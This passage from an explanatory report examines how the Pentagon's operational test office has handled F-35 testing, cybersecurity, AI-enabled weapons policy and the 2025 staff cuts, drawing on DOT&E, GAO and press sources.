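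This test was easier than an enemy attack would be, because the unit knew about the outage in advance and had time to prepare. DOT&E recommended testing the remaining conditions, and in the summer of 2024 the team cut squadron servers off from their national hub. DOT&E was still analyzing the data when it wrote the FY2024 article. The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with ODIN. DOT&E asked the program office to reduce inaccurate records in ODIN, and asked the operational test team to survey users of each major new version. New hardware has made the ALIS software faster, but many usability problems remained in early 2024.

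### When the aircraft takes control

One F-35 update added the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a clear case of autonomy. It takes over the controls if it predicts an imminent crash into the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It can predict the crash by comparing the aircraft's likely path with a terrain map, which requires no machine learning.

The program fielded the function on the F-35A and F-35B with software version 30P03.03. The F-35C did not get it then because developers moved on to the next version before finishing testing on that variant. DOT&E reported that version 30P03.03 had no formal operational test because it "did not deliver new combat capability."

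The reason makes some sense, since operational tests are expensive and a device that prevents crashes does not help a pilot find or destroy a target. But pilots also fly low in combat, where an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy radar. A test with ordinary pilots could show how often this happens and whether they trust the system enough to leave it on. DOT&E's short account gives no figures for rescues or false interventions. This small example shows that an autonomous function can reach pilots without an operational test of the version that introduced it, even in a program that DOT&E watches closely.

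### Cybersecurity

In FY2020, 62 percent of test plans noted limits on cybersecurity testing. For most of the planned tests, then, testers knew beforehand that they would be unable to examine something properly. The figure does not measure how many systems were insecure. One cause DOT&E named was that testers lacked adequate tools for specialized connections such as tactical data links and aircraft transponders, which work differently from office networks.

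DOT&E also wrote that cyber flaws had for several years been the most common reason for finding a system less than fully survivable. They were still the main reason in FY2025, although half of the systems that received a survivability verdict that year were judged survivable. Testers examined cyber threats more often than jamming or chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which may partly explain why they found so many cyber flaws.

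The F-35 test team carried out only three of the nine cyber test events it had planned for FY2025, mainly because it had lost so many people. DOT&E added that the program office's funding priorities had also limited testing. The three events still revealed new deficiencies, though the program had fixed many of the old ones. Frequent software updates add to the problem because each one can introduce a new vulnerability. In FY2024, DOT&E warned that the pace of updates was straining the test teams and that some capabilities would reach the field without full cyber testing.

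Cyber testing is also difficult in practice because an attack can damage an aircraft's systems, and testers are reluctant to risk a jet that has to fly. The F-35 testers have used permanently grounded aircraft, but software developers need the same aircraft, which limits how aggressive the tests can be. DOT&E recommended test benches that combine real F-35 hardware and software, which hackers could attack without restraint. The program office also set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber testing, but its transfer was late.

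### Where the AI results would be

The F-35 articles for FY2024 and FY2025 give no measured performance for any AI component, such as a detection rate for an image recognizer or a comparison of pilots with and without an AI aid. The closest thing in the earlier articles is DOT&E's FY2022 remark that testers had found deficiencies in "fusion," the combining of sensor readings. DOT&E did not say whether the fusion software uses machine learning, how often it was wrong, or how its errors affected the mission.

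Evaluating the F-35 as a whole could not show whether its fused picture is accurate, just as the tank company's results could not show whether its image-recognition aid had worked. Testers would have to compare the fused picture with the true positions of the aircraft around the F-35. The F-35 program is better equipped to do this than most because it has run 64 simulated trials. The simulator records battles in which the true positions are known, so the necessary data may already exist in classified form.

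## How DOT&E planned to test AI, and what outside auditors found

DOT&E changed how it framed AI several times between FY2019 and FY2025. In FY2019 AI was one of several subjects on which the office funded research. By FY2021 DOT&E named it first among the technologies that would strain the Pentagon's capacity, facilities and methods for testing. In FY2024 the office cited AI as a reason to keep testing systems for as long as they are in use. In FY2025 it focused mainly on faster acquisition and mentioned AI mostly in passing, as a capability that testers must keep up with, something enemies would use, and a future benefit of better test data.

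DOT&E's proposed remedies changed less than its stated reasons for them. In the FY2021 introduction, DOT&E repeated the FY2000 complaint that weapons were outpacing tests. It also recalled four ideas that Defense Secretary William Perry had put forward in 1995, all of which it considered still valid: involve testers earlier, make better use of simulation, combine different types of tests, and test during training exercises. DOT&E also wanted to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and it used the same words in FY2025. The stated purpose in FY2021 was to make testing better and more efficient, but by FY2025 it was to get weapons into the field sooner. Perry's ideas are evidently hard to carry out, with or without AI, since they are still proposals after 30 years.

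### Why one final test is not enough

A traditional operational test relies on sampling. Testers fire a few missiles from the production line, and the results are good evidence about the rest because they all have the same design.

This reasoning does not hold for the tank company's image-recognition aid. Suppose the aid passes its operational test in the spring, and over the summer the developers retrain it with added pictures of trucks under netting. The new version finds those trucks but may miss others that the old version found, such as trucks at night. The spring test did not evaluate this new version, which crews now use.

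The aid can also get worse without any change to its software. If the enemy repaints its trucks, or the company moves from desert to forest, the video no longer resembles the training pictures and the aid makes more errors. A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because it can change from day to day without a new release.

Troops, ranges and testers are too scarce to repeat the full operational test after every change, though that would be the safest approach. In FY2024 DOT&E concluded that "dedicated operational tests alone" could not deal with the complexity of software and AI models. It wanted evidence from every stage of a system's life. Developers' tests are cheap and can cover thousands of images, though usually in controlled conditions. Simulation can vary the weather, terrain and enemy more than any range can. An operational test shows how real crews use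 the system, and monitoring after fielding shows whether earlier results still hold.

Combining this evidence is harder than collecting it. Suppose the old version found 160 of 200 trucks in its operational test. After the update, the testers can afford a trial with only 20 trucks, and the new version finds 15. By the same Wilson method as before, the new trial alone is compatible with a true detection rate from 53 to 89 percent. If the testers count each old result as a quarter of a new one, they have the equivalent of 55 trucks found out of 70, and the range narrows to 68 to 87 percent.

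But the one-quarter weight is a guess. If the update ruined the aid's performance at night, the old results should get almost no weight, and the combined figure hides the failure. In its FY2024 account of its plans, DOT&E called for statistical methods for inferring a system's behavior from different kinds of evidence, but it gave no rule for choosing the weights.

Monitoring can also miss errors in combat, where nobody knows the location of every truck as testers do on a range. A truck that the aid misses may therefore leave no trace in the data. Software can usefully warn that the video looks unfamiliar, but those warnings don't show how often the aid is wrong. The F-35 program has yet to automate the recording of in-flight resets, which is a much simpler task.

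### From the 2021 plan to the 2024 policy

In January 2021 DOT&E released a science and technology plan with five focus areas: software and cybersecurity, new testing capabilities, integrated testing, digital tools, and the workforce. AI was not a separate area. That summer the office also created a division for "Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies," whose staff would work full-time on future testing problems. Its first assignments were guidance on cybersecurity testing and on checking simulations, with AI left for later.

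In DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* (2022), the Army wrote that it looked forward to "DOT&E level policy" on AI, machine learning and robotics. That policy came out almost three years later. The Army also argued that the services should keep control of the test facilities for new technologies. It was asking DOT&E to write the rules and leave the testing to the Army, which is roughly how the system already worked for other weapons.

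DOT&E's director, Nickolas Guertin, issued a strategy with five "pillars" in June 2022, and an implementation plan followed in April 2023. The fourth pillar concerned weapons "built to change over time." Its goals included adequately assessing the "operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems and being able to test and monitor programs throughout their use. The plan also called for research to define the criteria and metrics for judging AI, which DOT&E had not settled when it committed to assessing these systems.

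In December 2024, Guertin's successor, Douglas Schmidt, signed a new general policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), along with five manuals. One was the department's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, called it "an initial starting point" for developing good practice.

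### What the manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems across the department, whether or not they are on DOT&E's oversight list. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, as they would for the image-recognition aid. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, until methods for testing them mature. (Test plans must nevertheless account for "hallucinations," which the glossary defines as a fault in generated content.)

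The most important rules are about data. Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on a second. They share a third set with the testers to measure how well the finished model works. The fourth, the independent test set, must contain nothing from the other three, and the developers never see it. If they did, they could tune the model to the test pictures, perhaps without meaning to. The independent set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and it should allow for false or misleading inputs. Keeping this set separate also partly answers an objection to using more of the developers' own data, which is that developers have an interest in good results.

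Testers must then evaluate the model as part of the complete system, with its users, to find out whether crews can predict what the system will do, understand its decisions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its data or disguising what it sees. Each program's test strategy must contain a "model card" and "data cards," short documents on what the model can do, where it fails and where its data came from. Testers are also supposed to help shape contracts to get access to the training data and the model, which a company might otherwise refuse to share.

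After fielding, the program needs a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again. Test organizations must make it possible to detect drift promptly and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and rollback to an earlier software version.

These requirements are sensible and address most of the problems with the tank company's aid, but the manual contains almost no numbers. It gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples of metrics. Precision is the share of the aid's boxes that really contain vehicles, and recall is the share of vehicles that get a box. Each program decides what scores are good enough, how large the independent test set should be and how much drift should trigger a new test. Some freedom is unavoidable, since missing a truck and mistaking an ambulance for a tank differ greatly in seriousness. But this freedom also means two programs could both follow the manual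 while one tested far less rigorously than the other.

### What DOT&E delivered

For FY2024, DOT&E reported that under the fourth pillar it had finished the new policy, held workshops on digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems) and on trust in AI, and set up a repository where testers could compare software testing tools. It also reported using a "harness," a shared software platform for AI testing, to run example cases through the test process.

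All of this could help testers, but none of it shows that they can judge an AI-enabled weapon in realistic combat conditions. Showing that would require a named system, results on data its developers had never seen, a trial with ordinary troops, and a new test after an update. In its account of the fourth pillar, DOT&E named no system that had been through these steps.

The FY2025 report includes a table that tracks whether DOT&E has dealt with requests from Congress. The table lists "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability," which a Senate Armed Services Committee report requested, as "Complete." That status means DOT&E has dealt with the request, not that it has finished testing whether military AI can survive attack. The table gives no findings.

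The FY2024 report included a chapter on the implementation plan. The FY2025 report has no such chapter, and its introduction, executive summary and resources chapter do not mention the plan. The introduction still includes some of the plan's aims, such as better data sharing and more training for testers. But DOT&E no longer reports progress on the plan's AI goals in any of these sections, which makes it harder to hold the office accountable for them.

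In March 2026, 15 months after the AI manual took effect, DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals. It did not say what would happen to the AI manual. A revision could add the missing methods for generative AI or weaken requirements that slow programs down.

### The staff cuts of May 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's May 27, 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cut the office to a maximum of 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The memo did not identify the functions or explain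 the estimate.

Hegseth later made a broader argument for speed, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one, and AI software can go out of date quickly. But skipping a test does not remove a fault, and if the tank company's aid misses trucks under netting, the crews will find out in combat.

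Published figures for the size of the cut range from about half to three-quarters because they start from different totals. Breaking Defense reported that DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. A defense official gave a total of 94 staff, including military personnel, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Going from 94 to the new total of about 45 is a cut of just over half.

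GAO broke down the authorized civilian positions by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because the table omits some units that the reorganization abolished. Military Times reported that the abolished units included the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. This directorate was particularly relevant to AI because DOT&E had created it four years earlier, in 2021, to prepare for new technology. Its staff may have moved elsewhere in the office.

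### What outside auditors found

A National Academies committee of outside experts examined AI testing in the Air Force for *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), using evidence from the military and industry. The committee found that the Air Force was at an early stage in its use of modern AI and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of testing it. The study came out before DOT&E's manual, so it can't be used to judge whether the manual helped.

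In December 2025 GAO published a review comparing the testing policies of the Pentagon and the services with leading practices in product development. Those practices are involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and continuing to ask users for their views, which is close to what DOT&E had been recommending. GAO found that policies for the two main routes for buying weapons largely did not reflect them. It made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which GAO identified as a recommendation to the Navy about agreements with users. By August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of the 13, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The review covered weapons in general, but an AI program that follows outdated policies is also likely to involve testers late.

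GAO's June 2026 audit examined the staff cuts using staffing records, interviews with officials and documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages its test data. The auditors found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining action officers, who each follow particular weapons programs, had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. The end of contractor support also cut them off from the institute's central test database for about two months. This loss would be especially damaging for AI, because testing throughout a system's life depends on comparing new results with old ones.

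The audit's evidence about risk comes largely from the action officers, who had lost colleagues in the staff cuts and had reason to object. Military Times noted that GAO had not identified any fielded weapon with a fault the smaller staff had missed. It may be too early for such a case to appear, and a smaller office is also less likely to find one.

GAO also raised the problem of the "middle tier of acquisition," a fast route for prototypes and urgently needed equipment. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in FY2024 to watch more of these projects, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. The AI manual still applies to these projects, but without DOT&E's oversight the services largely judge for themselves whether they have followed it. GAO made no recommendations in this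 audit, but it raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such projects.

### How many programs DOT&E oversees

DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in FY2024 to 173 in FY2025. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives a figure of 152 for August 2025, down from 251 in May, because it counts only programs marked for operational testing. DOT&E's 173, as of September 30, also includes programs that it oversees only for live-fire testing, such as the Army's new XM7 rifle, which lost its operational oversight. If the list did not otherwise change between August and September, 21 programs were on it only for live-fire testing. The smaller number is more relevant to AI because most of the manual's requirements concern operational testing.

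DOT&E removed some programs for reasons other than the cuts. Some had finished testing, some had been canceled, and DOT&E merged others into single entries. In other cases it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, as with a portable detector for chemical weapons. After the detector's operational test in August 2024, its developers changed the detection algorithms to reduce false alarms. DOT&E wrote that the retesting needed for an accurate evaluation was not complete, but it removed the detector from oversight in July 2025 because development had "stabilized." The program planned to check the new software with soldiers a few months later.
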